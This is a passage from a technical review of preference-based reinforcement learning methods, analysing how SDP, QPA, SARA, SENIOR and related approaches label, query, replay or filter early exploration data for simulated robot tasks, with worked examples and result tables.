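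These experiments are weaker evidence of tolerance for wrong labels than the scores suggest, because the zero labels may be nearly right for the target task. A robot that briefly stands up probably earns less when the task is to walk, and an arm that sometimes opens a drawer does little to open a door. A return of 194 in Walker-stand is about 0.19 per step. If the same behaviour earned as much in Walker-walk, the value error would be about 19, so the actual error is probably smaller. Scoring the transferred data with the target task's reward would show how wrong the zeros were.

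There is a large untested range between these policies and the fully trained one that made SDP fail. Data from a policy at 40% or 60% of full performance may help or harm, and the results don't show at what level it starts to harm. This gap matters in practice because old logs from a half-working controller are an obvious source of data.

### Labels frozen at zero

SDP depends on PEBBLE's routine relabelling. Muslimani and Taylor tested a version that left the exploration data labelled zero for the whole run. It performed worse in Walker-walk with ratings, the only task they report for this test. They argue that freezing the labels preserves the incorrect reward, whereas relabelling may reduce the error over time.

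That explanation is in tension with their other argument, that the zeros do little harm because random transitions earn almost nothing. Both could be true if the few higher-reward steps matter most. Some random steps in Walker-walk earn up to 0.29 and others earn 0.0015, and an agent that can barely stand needs to learn from that difference. Frozen zeros permanently remove the difference from the exploration data.

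Frozen labels have a further reason to cause harm when the teacher gives comparisons, though this is a mathematical argument and not a finding of Muslimani and Taylor. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't fix the overall level of the learned reward, so a reward model can match the teacher's preferences perfectly while all its predictions are below zero. If the exploration data keep a label of exactly zero, they then have the highest reward in the buffer.

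The table shows two invented reward models. Model B's predictions are all 0.10 lower than model A's. The values assume that the robot repeats the behaviour indefinitely and that $\gamma=0.99$.

| Behaviour | Model A, reward per step | Model B, reward per step | Value under B, all data relabelled | Value under B, exploration frozen at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing (exploration data) | 0.00 | −0.10 | −10 | 0 |
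| Shuffling forwards | 0.02 | −0.08 | −8 | −8 |
| Walking | 0.06 | −0.04 | −4 | −4 |

Over 50 steps, walking earns 2 more reward than shuffling under either model, so both give a probability of 0.88 that the teacher prefers walking. Walking also has the highest value under both models with relabelling, but with frozen labels, flailing has the highest value under model B.

The effect would be somewhat weaker in a real buffer, because any new flailing by the agent gets the current label of −0.10. If 80% of the flailing transitions are old ones with frozen labels, the average label for flailing is −0.02 and its value is −2, which is still higher than the value of walking.

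Fixed minimum-reward labels can misrank behaviors even if the reward scale as a whole doesn't shift. SDP's reward model starts with predictions near zero. Suppose the teacher then prefers walking to shuffling, and the predicted reward for shuffling drops to −0.02. The flailing data, still labeled zero, now look better than shuffling, although shuffling is closer to what the teacher wants.

The activation function on the reward model's output affects how negative its predictions can get. Tanh allows predictions down to −1. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers, often to a hundredth of their size, so a prediction of −0.10 would need a raw output of −10. SDP used leaky ReLU on most tasks, which makes large negative rewards less likely on those tasks, but a prediction of −0.02 would still rank below a label fixed at zero.

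This argument can't explain the Walker-walk result, because that experiment used ratings. A rating gives the total reward of a segment, so subtracting 0.10 from every step would lower each 50-step prediction by 5, and a prediction that had been correct would have a squared error of 25. Training would quickly undo the shift. Repeating the frozen-label test with comparisons, while recording the average predicted reward, would show whether the problem occurs in practice.

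### Amount of data, amount of feedback and wrong answers

Muslimani and Taylor also tested 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 zero-labelled transitions. In Walker-walk with ratings, 5,000 gave the worst results, while the two larger amounts performed similarly. They observed similar gains with comparisons in Cheetah-run, and the 2024 version of the paper adds Door-open. Most of the benefit may therefore come from about the first 15,000 transitions, which matters when each step adds wear to a real robot.

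All of these data came from random policies. More data make the estimates steadier but also give false labels more weight. In a buffer of 500,000 transitions, 50,000 exploration transitions make up 10% of each training batch on average, and 5,000 make up 1%. A smaller set is therefore safer when the labels might be badly wrong.

SDP beat R-PEBBLE in Walker-walk with 60, 100 and 200 ratings. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) found that it beat PEBBLE in Cheetah-run with the same numbers of comparisons, and they report similar results in Door-open. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one particular feedback budget, but these tests cover only a narrow range of budgets. With enough feedback, the teacher's answers should teach the reward model everything the minimum-reward labels did, so the advantage should shrink.

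How much feedback is enough depends on the task, since in Hammer SDP still made a large difference with 7,500 comparisons. Whether the original algorithm has started to learn is probably a better guide than the number of comparisons.

In the 2024 version, Muslimani and Taylor also tested simulated teachers that make mistakes. For comparisons, they reversed each answer with 10% probability. For ratings, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rounded to the nearest whole number. Both SDP and the original algorithms performed worse, but SDP kept its advantage.

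Noise in the ratings matters more for bad behaviour than for good. A 50-step segment that earns 0.8 per step has a true rating of 40, so an error of 1 hardly matters. A segment of the same length that earns 0.03 per step has a true rating of 1.5, and the same error would change it to 0.5 or 2.5. The zero labels give the reward model noise-free information about this kind of low-reward behaviour, which may be why SDP still performed well despite the noise.

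However, an error rate of 10% is fairly mild. PEBBLE did much worse in RIME's experiments when 30% of the answers were wrong, and the 2024 test doesn't show whether SDP's advantage would hold at that error rate.

### Tasks whose lowest reward is unknown

Muslimani and Taylor assume that the lowest reward is zero and say that this loses no generality. Their experiments don't test a task where the engineer has to guess this value. Real applications usually have no reward function, so the engineer can't look up the lowest reward.

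When the reward model learns from comparisons, the exact value of the minimum-reward label probably matters little if every episode has the same length and the algorithm relabels its data. Pre-training the reward model on −5 instead of 0 would start all its predictions near −5, and the comparisons would then raise some and lower others. The agent would still rank behaviours the same way. The main practical limit is the reward model's output function, since a model with a tanh output can't learn a label of −5.

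The label doesn't have to be the lowest value the reward model can predict. On the three tasks where SDP used tanh, the label of zero was in the middle of the range from −1 to 1, so later feedback could push the predicted reward for other behaviour below that of the exploration data. SDP did especially well on those tasks.

Ratings are different because they fix the scale. If exploration earns −1 per step and the engineer labels it zero, the long-run value is too high by 100. To avoid this, the teacher could rate a few exploration segments first. If ten 50-step segments have an average rating of −20, a label of −0.4 per step is a sensible choice. This uses a little feedback, but the engineer no longer has to guess the label.

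### Early steps that look worthless

Many tasks need steps that earn no reward themselves. For example, a robot arm has to reach a door handle before turning it. Random data may contain such movements, and SDP gives them the same zero reward as aimless ones.

If the true reward for reaching is zero, the label is correct and does no direct harm. The critic can still learn that the step is valuable. Suppose success comes 60 steps later and each step from then on earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the early step is $0.99^{60}\times 100\approx 55$. But the critic can learn this only if the buffer contains transitions that lead from the handle to success, and random exploration rarely gets that far.

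Human teachers usually value progress, so a reward function learned from their answers will reward it. Labeling a transition that makes progress with zero is therefore wrong by the teacher's standard. In SDP this error should be temporary, because the zeros stop being training data once feedback begins. But correcting it uses some of that feedback, which is a bigger problem with 50 comparisons than with 5,000.

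In the study with human teachers, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on Pendulum-swingup, even though the pole has to pass through low positions before it can balance at the top. This is somewhat reassuring, but Muslimani and Taylor had told the participants to prefer clips in which the pole swings higher. A teacher who rewarded only a balanced pole would have given the early swings no credit.

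### Rewards that come only with success

When a task gives zero reward until the agent succeeds, zero is the correct label for almost every exploration transition, but these labels don't indicate which actions lead toward success. Similarly, a simulated teacher can't rank two segments without a success, because their reward sums are equal. If one segment in 200 contains a success, a first session of 20 pairs has only about an 18% chance of including a success.

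In the maze experiments where Yu and colleagues found that zero labels helped, the dataset also included expert transitions with true rewards, so the critic could propagate value back from successes. An agent that has just finished exploring usually has no successes in its data.

Related evidence comes from outside preference learning. Li and colleagues' ExPLORe method labels old data with a predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In their experiments, these optimistic labels did better than those from a "naïve" version without the bonus in AntMaze and on robot-arm tasks with camera images.

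The naïve labels are learned predictions, but before the first success they should be nearly the same as minimum-reward labels, because a reward model that has only seen failure will predict the reward for failure everywhere. The comparison therefore suggests that minimum-reward labels are a poor choice before an agent's first success. The evidence is indirect because ExPLORe's agent receives true rewards as it acts and its old data came from purposeful behaviour.

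An accidental success would be the most harmful transition to mislabel. If a random policy succeeds on 5 of its 50,000 steps, SDP labels all 5 as failures and never shows them to the teacher, because the data are not in the query pool. The labels are still almost perfect on average, so checking average quality would not reveal the problem. Where software can detect success, it would make sense to remove the successful episodes from the zero-labelled set and show them to the teacher.

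### Episodes that end early

The level of the reward matters again when an episode can end before its time limit, for example because a robot falls. The agent's behavior then affects how many rewards it collects as well as how large they are. Suppose a reward model predicts −0.10 for every step. A robot that falls after 20 steps has a discounted return of about −1.8, and one that never falls has a return of about −10, so the agent does better by falling. If the model predicts +0.10 instead, the returns are about 1.8 and 10, and the agent does better by staying up. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish these two reward models.

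Zero labels put the reward level between these two cases, where falling and staying up look equally good. This is a serious error in a task like Hopper, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays up. With a discount factor of 0.99, never falling is worth 100, while falling after 20 steps is worth about 18.

In a task that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal, zero is the highest reward. Labelling aimless wandering with zero would therefore rate it as highly as reaching the goal. The correct minimum-reward label is −1, so an engineer has to check the sign of the reward before copying SDP's default of zero.

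None of this affects SDP's results on the control tasks, where episodes run for a fixed number of steps. But it could matter a lot if someone applies the method to a robot whose episodes end when it falls.

Comparisons between segments of different lengths would give the reward model some information about the overall level of the reward. If one segment has 50 steps, the other ended after 30, and their predicted sums are equal, raising every prediction by 0.10 adds 5 to the first sum and 3 to the second. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the longer segment then rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Training on labels from a teacher who prefers the robot that stayed up would therefore raise all the predicted rewards, which favours survival. An algorithm that draws only full 50-step segments doesn't get this information and never shows the teacher an episode that ended sooner.

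## Excluding exploration data from queries, replay and training sets

Excluding an exploration transition avoids the risk of mislabeling it but can also discard useful information. How much information is lost depends on where the engineer excludes the transition, and all of it is lost only if the transition is deleted from every store. The critic can still learn where an action leads from a transition that the teacher never judges, and a transition that SDP doesn't label as bad can still enter the replay buffer with a predicted reward.

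### SDP's switch for entropy exploration

SDP's minimum-reward set always contains the 50,000 random-policy transitions, and a switch controls whether it also includes the 9,000 steps of entropy exploration. Muslimani and Taylor excluded those steps for Walker-walk, Cartpole-swingup and Quadruped-walk with comparisons, and for the user study. They included them in the other experiments, although the 2024 version also excluded them for Door-open.

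They don't explain these choices or report an ablation. A plausible reason is that entropy exploration finds behaviour that random actions almost never produce. Random pushes mostly cancel out. If a robot makes 100 one-unit pushes, each randomly left or right, it typically ends up about 10 units ($\sqrt{100}$) from where it started, while 100 pushes in one direction would take it 100 units. An agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states learns to push consistently, and a legged robot may learn to get up.

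Whether getting up earns any true reward depends on the task. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward with terms for an upright torso and forward speed in Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, and a reward that depends only on forward speed in Cheetah-run. A new posture can therefore earn reward in the walking tasks but not in Cheetah-run, which matches SDP's settings for Walker-walk (off) and Cheetah-run (on).

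Quadruped-walk doesn't fit this explanation, because the switch was on with ratings and off with comparisons. Both cases used the same robot, task and exploration method, so the exploration data should have been about equally good. Muslimani and Taylor may have picked whichever setting performed better, or may have had a reason unrelated to data quality.

With comparisons, SDP significantly improved 11 of 12 results on the three tasks where the switch was off, and 12 of 24 on the six tasks where it was on. This difference may support excluding the entropy-exploration steps, but it could also come from the tasks themselves, since all five robot-arm tasks are in the second group. Running the same task with both settings would separate the two explanations. Plotting the true rewards of the 9,000 steps, as Muslimani and Taylor did for the random-policy data, would be an even easier check.

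It's also unclear what happens to the 9,000 steps when the switch is off. SDP's query pool starts empty, which suggests that the teacher doesn't judge them, but they could either stay in the replay buffer with predicted rewards or be discarded. If they stay, SDP treats them as PEBBLE would. If they are discarded, the agent loses its only record of coordinated movement from before the first query.

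In a reimplementation of SDP, keeping the steps in the replay buffer with predicted rewards seems safer. The critic then still trains on the more varied data. The minimum-reward set loses 9,000 of its 59,000 examples, or about 15%, but keeps all 50,000 random-policy transitions. The loss may reduce performance slightly, since more data improved SDP's final performance in Walker-walk with ratings.

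### Asking about what the agent does now

Query selection methods designed to pick the most informative pairs often do little better than random selection. Hu and colleagues attribute this to query-policy misalignment, in which many selected segments show behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. The teacher's answers may improve the reward model overall but provide little information about the states that the agent currently visits.

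They demonstrate the problem with an agent that must cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The true reward is the negative distance to the goal. A simulated teacher answers eight queries, one per session, about pairs of five-step segments. After a random first query, PEBBLE selects segments either at random, by disagreement between its reward networks, or from recent behaviour.

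Random and disagreement-based selection mostly picked segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned best when segments were selected from its recent behaviour. The resulting predicted reward differed from the true reward but penalised detours more strictly, which was more useful for finding the direct route.

Hu and colleagues also looked for misalignment in Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. They calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries and much higher when the queries came from recent behaviour instead. This difference is almost guaranteed, because a recent policy resembles the current one. The learning curves are better evidence, because changing only the query selection clearly improved performance in all three tasks.

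QPA (query-policy alignment) makes three changes to PEBBLE. It draws queries at random from the most recent episodes, usually the last ten, and trains the critic more often on those same episodes. It also cuts each judged pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, and trains the reward model on them with the teacher's original answer.

A bound on the critic's error motivates the first two changes. Suppose that, averaged over the steps the current policy takes, the reward model is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the critic is off by at most $\alpha$ from the correct values under the predicted reward. The critic's average error under the true reward is then at most

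$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With $\epsilon=0.02$, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 3. Errors in regions the policy never visits don't affect the bound, so a small feedback budget is more effective if the teacher judges current behaviour.

The proof of the bound adds up the reward errors across steps and assumes that the policy visits states with the same frequencies at each step. This assumption holds for long-run averages but not for the start of an episode, when a robot may be lying on the ground. More importantly, a critic can evaluate the current policy accurately without showing which change would improve it. To find an improvement, the agent has to try actions that the current policy seldom takes, and the reward model may not have been trained on them yet.

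QPA still depends on exploration while the agent acts. When Hu and colleagues removed SAC's bonus for random actions, performance suffered. They distinguish exploring in the environment, which gives the teacher new behaviour to judge, from exploring in the choice of queries, which uses up feedback on whatever is in the buffer.

### How much exploration data QPA leaves out

QPA's restriction removes less exploration data than one might expect. In Walker-walk, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, Hu and colleagues ran 9,000 steps of exploration, then collected 10 comparisons in a feedback session every 20,000 steps, for a total of 100. PEBBLE drew its queries from the last 100 episodes, and QPA from the last 10.

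The table shows what share of each pool would come from exploration, assuming that the first session follows directly after the exploration phase.

| Feedback session | Episodes so far | Share of PEBBLE's pool | Share of QPA's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 29 | 31% | 0% |
| 3 | 49 | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 69 | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 89 | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 109 | 0% | 0% |

With random selection, about 35 of the 200 segments the teacher judges over the whole run would be exploration segments if drawn from PEBBLE's pool, and 20 if drawn from QPA's, a difference of only 15. About 150 of the 200 segments from PEBBLE's pool would be older than the last ten episodes, so roughly nine in ten of these outdated segments would come from after the exploration phase. These figures are approximate because PEBBLE selected its queries by disagreement in these experiments. Still, QPA's results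 are mainly evidence against asking about old behaviour in general, and only weak evidence about exploration data.

In the first session, neither pool can exclude exploration data, because the agent hasn't collected any other data yet. SDP avoids this problem by running its agent update phase before the first query. An engineer could do the same with QPA, but the agent would then spend longer learning from a reward model without feedback.

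### What restricting the queries gained

The next table gives final scores averaged over five runs with an error-free simulated teacher. The last three tasks are from Meta-World, where the scores are success rates in percent.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
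| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row and in six further settings with other budgets. This consistency is more convincing than the individual differences. On the Meta-World tasks, QPA beats PEBBLE by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and most of the standard deviations there are around 40 points. The gain is much clearer in Walker-walk, where QPA beats PEBBLE by 414 points and the standard deviations are 133 and 163.

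These scores reflect all three of QPA's changes. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped, and combining it with the new replay scheme was essential to QPA's performance. Snippets helped on most tasks but not all.

In the most direct test of excluding old data from queries, drawing 20% or 50% of the segments from the entire replay buffer made performance worse on the locomotion tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that old data contain high-reward segments only by chance, so searching there wastes feedback. This seems right when the agent is improving steadily. But if a policy is stuck repeating a poor behavior, its last ten episodes all show that behavior, and an older segment may be the only example of anything better.

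A pool can also be too small. With only five episodes, the two segments in a pair are more likely to resemble each other, which Hu and colleagues suggest may be why the smaller pool didn't always help. With 50 episodes, QPA lost its advantage in Quadruped-run. Hu and colleagues used 30 episodes for Drawer-open and Door-unlock and 60 for Door-open, so ten is only a starting point.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents in Cheetah-run on 100 comparisons they made themselves, and QPA again learned better than PEBBLE. This result is encouraging but limited, because the teachers knew the method and the experiment covered only one task.

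PEBBLE scored 389 on Walker-walk in Hu and colleagues' experiments but only 174 in Muslimani and Taylor's SDP experiments, although both used 100 comparisons, 50-step segments and 9,000 exploration steps. SURF scored 611 in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 202 in the SDP experiments, where even SDP + SURF reached only 436. Muslimani and Taylor gave their baselines 50,000 random-policy transitions, while Hu and colleagues did not. The gap is consistent with the suspicion that this random data weakened the SDP baselines by filling their query pools with useless segments.

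The experiments also differed in query selection and in the number of comparisons per session, so this isn't proof. Cheetah-run shows no similar gap. PEBBLE scored 521 after 100 comparisons here and 583 after 200 in the SDP experiments.

### The bad examples that recent queries leave out

Querying the teacher only about recent behaviour removes some of the contrast from the reward model's training data. Suppose a walker has learned to shuffle forwards without falling. Its last ten episodes contain only slow and slightly faster shuffling, and comparing them trains the reward model to assign higher rewards to speed. If no judged segment contains a fall, the reward model may also assign a high reward to a fast dive forwards. Training corrects this error only after the agent has dived and the teacher has judged the result.

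SDP's minimum-reward set can supply some of this contrast without using any queries. SDP trains the reward model and QPA restricts the query pool, so the two methods don't conflict, and combining them would be a reasonable experiment. The reward model would start out predicting low reward for flailing, and all later feedback would concern current behaviour. But training on the teacher's answers could gradually overwrite that initial prediction, since the zero-labelled examples are no longer in the training set.

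A teacher can also leave out bad data by declining to answer. B-Pref's skipping teacher does this when neither segment's true reward reaches a threshold, which rises with the agent's recent average return $\bar R$:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{H}{T}\,\bar R$$

$H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ is the length of an episode, and $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 0.1 when the agent's average return is 20, so the teacher judges a pair of exploration segments that earn 0.2 each. When the average return has risen to 600, the threshold is 3 and the teacher skips the same pair.

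This teacher therefore doesn't filter out exploration segments in the first session, when all the behaviour is poor and the threshold is low. It skips them mostly in later sessions. It also keeps the useful comparisons between good and bad segments, because it still answers if one of the two segments is good. If 31% of the pool is exploration data and the algorithm picks segments at random, only about 10% of pairs contain two exploration segments ($0.31^2\approx 0.10$), so skipping loses far fewer bad examples than removing exploration data from the pool.

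Skipping pairs would save less feedback if the engineer measured it in minutes rather than answers. In Hu and colleagues' human experiment, the teachers could skip pairs that were hard to judge, and these didn't count towards the 100 comparisons. But a person still has to watch both clips before deciding to skip.

### Replaying recent data more often without deleting the rest

QPA draws queries only from recent episodes but trains the critic on older ones as well. Half of each training batch comes from the last ten episodes and half from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay, and it is meant to make the critic most accurate for behaviour the teacher has recently judged.

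Hybrid replay draws 512 of the 1,024 transitions in a batch from each source. With 29 episodes stored, nine of them from exploration, uniform sampling would put about 318 exploration transitions in a batch, and hybrid replay puts in about 159. With 109 episodes, the numbers are about 85 and 42. Hybrid replay therefore halves the number of exploration transitions in a batch once the last ten episodes contain none, but it doesn't eliminate them.

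At the same time, recent transitions gain a lot of influence. If the buffer holds $M$ episodes, the critic trains on a transition from the last ten episodes

$$\frac{0.5/10+0.5/M}{0.5/M}=1+\frac{M}{10}$$

times as often as on an older one. That is about 4 times as often with 29 episodes and 12 times with 109.

Hu and colleagues varied the share of each batch that comes from recent episodes. Reducing it to zero, which restores uniform sampling, made performance worse, while raising it from 50% to 80% changed little. They didn't report a run with 100%, which would have tested the effect of deleting the old data. QPA also returns to uniform sampling once the feedback budget runs out, and in Walker-walk that raises the exploration data in each batch from 24 to 49 transitions at 189 episodes. The results support giving old data less weight while the reward model is still changing, but they don't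 support deleting it.

Deleting old data would save memory and permanently remove its labels, but the critic would no longer train on situations the agent has stopped encountering. A walker that hasn't fallen for ten episodes would have no falls left to learn from. As the critic trains only on successful steps, its estimates for falling states can drift, and a later policy may take risks that training on the earlier data would have prevented. Exploration data are especially useful here because they contain many failures and cover many postures.

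Deleting data abruptly can do more damage than losing it gradually. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, ICLR 2025) studied agents that train on a fixed dataset and then keep learning by acting. Under existing methods, agents forgot much of their pre-training when the dataset was discarded at the switch. Because the new experience differed from the dataset, the critic's estimates diverged as it adapted, and the policy followed the bad estimates.

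WSRL, a method from Zhou and colleagues, continues training a pre-trained agent without its old data. The pre-trained policy collects a small amount of new experience before training resumes, so the critic can adjust to the new data without diverging. WSRL learned faster and reached higher performance than methods that kept the old data.

WSRL's result applies only partly to exploration data in preference-based learning. Its agents had learned the task from real rewards, so they had useful knowledge to forget. When feedback begins, a PEBBLE agent has only learned to seek novelty, and its critic restarts from scratch. RIME and SDP carry a trained critic into the feedback phase, so deleting the old data at that point seems riskier for them. An engineer who needs to delete it can first let the agent collect some new episodes, which adds little overhead and follows the same principle as WSRL.

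### Filtering by similarity to preferred behaviour

A transition's age only roughly indicates its quality, because entropy exploration may produce a good stride in the first 9,000 steps and a trained agent may still fall at step 300,000. A learned filter can instead evaluate each trajectory by the behavior it contains.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) uses its method, SARA, to filter low-quality trajectories out of a dataset before training on the rest, although SARA's main purpose is to cope with teachers' mistakes. SARA uses the teacher's answers to divide behaviour into preferred and non-preferred examples, then trains a network to turn each example into a vector, so that preferred examples end up close together and apart from the others. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the vector that represents the preferred set.

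For example, a walking trajectory might have a similarity of 0.9 to the preferred set, a clumsy shuffle 0.5 and flailing 0.1. A cutoff of 0.4 would remove only the flailing, while 0.6 would also remove the shuffle, which may be the best a beginning agent can do. The right cutoff therefore changes as the agent improves, and a fixed one removes either too much early in training or too little later.

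SARA needs bad examples to learits representation. If an engineer removes them before training, the network has nothing to contrast with preferred behaviour. SARA also needs feedback, so it can't filter exploration data before the first feedback session. It makes most sense to apply SARA later, to the policy's training data, and keep the rejected trajectories for the reward model.

Similarity to preferred behaviour is also a poor measure of how useful a transition is for learning the dynamics. A robot arm that pushes a door the wrong way doesn't resemble success, but the critic can still learn the effect of pushing from it. The filter may also discard rare but valuable routes, such as a shorter path to the right of an obstacle when every preferred trajectory goes left. Keeping a random sample of the rejected data would limit both losses.

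### Collecting better data early

An engineer can also reduce the need to exclude data by making the agent explore more selectively. This is difficult because the useful directions to explore depend on the task, and the agent knows nothing about the task before the teacher's first answer.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the teacher's answers to guide exploration as soon as they arrive. It rewards the agent for visiting states that the teacher's preferences favour and that the agent has seldom visited. Entropy exploration would reward a robot arm equally for waving in an empty corner and for approaching a door handle in a new way. Once the teacher has preferred segments in which the arm moves towards the door, SENIOR directs the arm towards new ways of approaching the handle.

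SENIOR also selects pairs of segments that contain clear motion in different directions, since these are easier for a person to compare. Two segments in which the arm barely moves would make a poor query even if the reward networks disagree about them. This excludes uninformative exploration segments based on their content, so an early segment with clear movement can still be shown to the teacher.

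Ni and colleagues report that SENIOR needed less feedback and learned faster than five existing methods on six simulated manipulation tasks, and they also tested it on four real-world tasks. However, the approach sacrifices some coverage. If the first few answers are wrong or reflect only part of what the teacher wants, the agent will explore the wrong region more thoroughly and produce fewer segments that could correct the mistake. A short phase of undirected exploration before the first query, kept in the replay buffer, partly protects against this.
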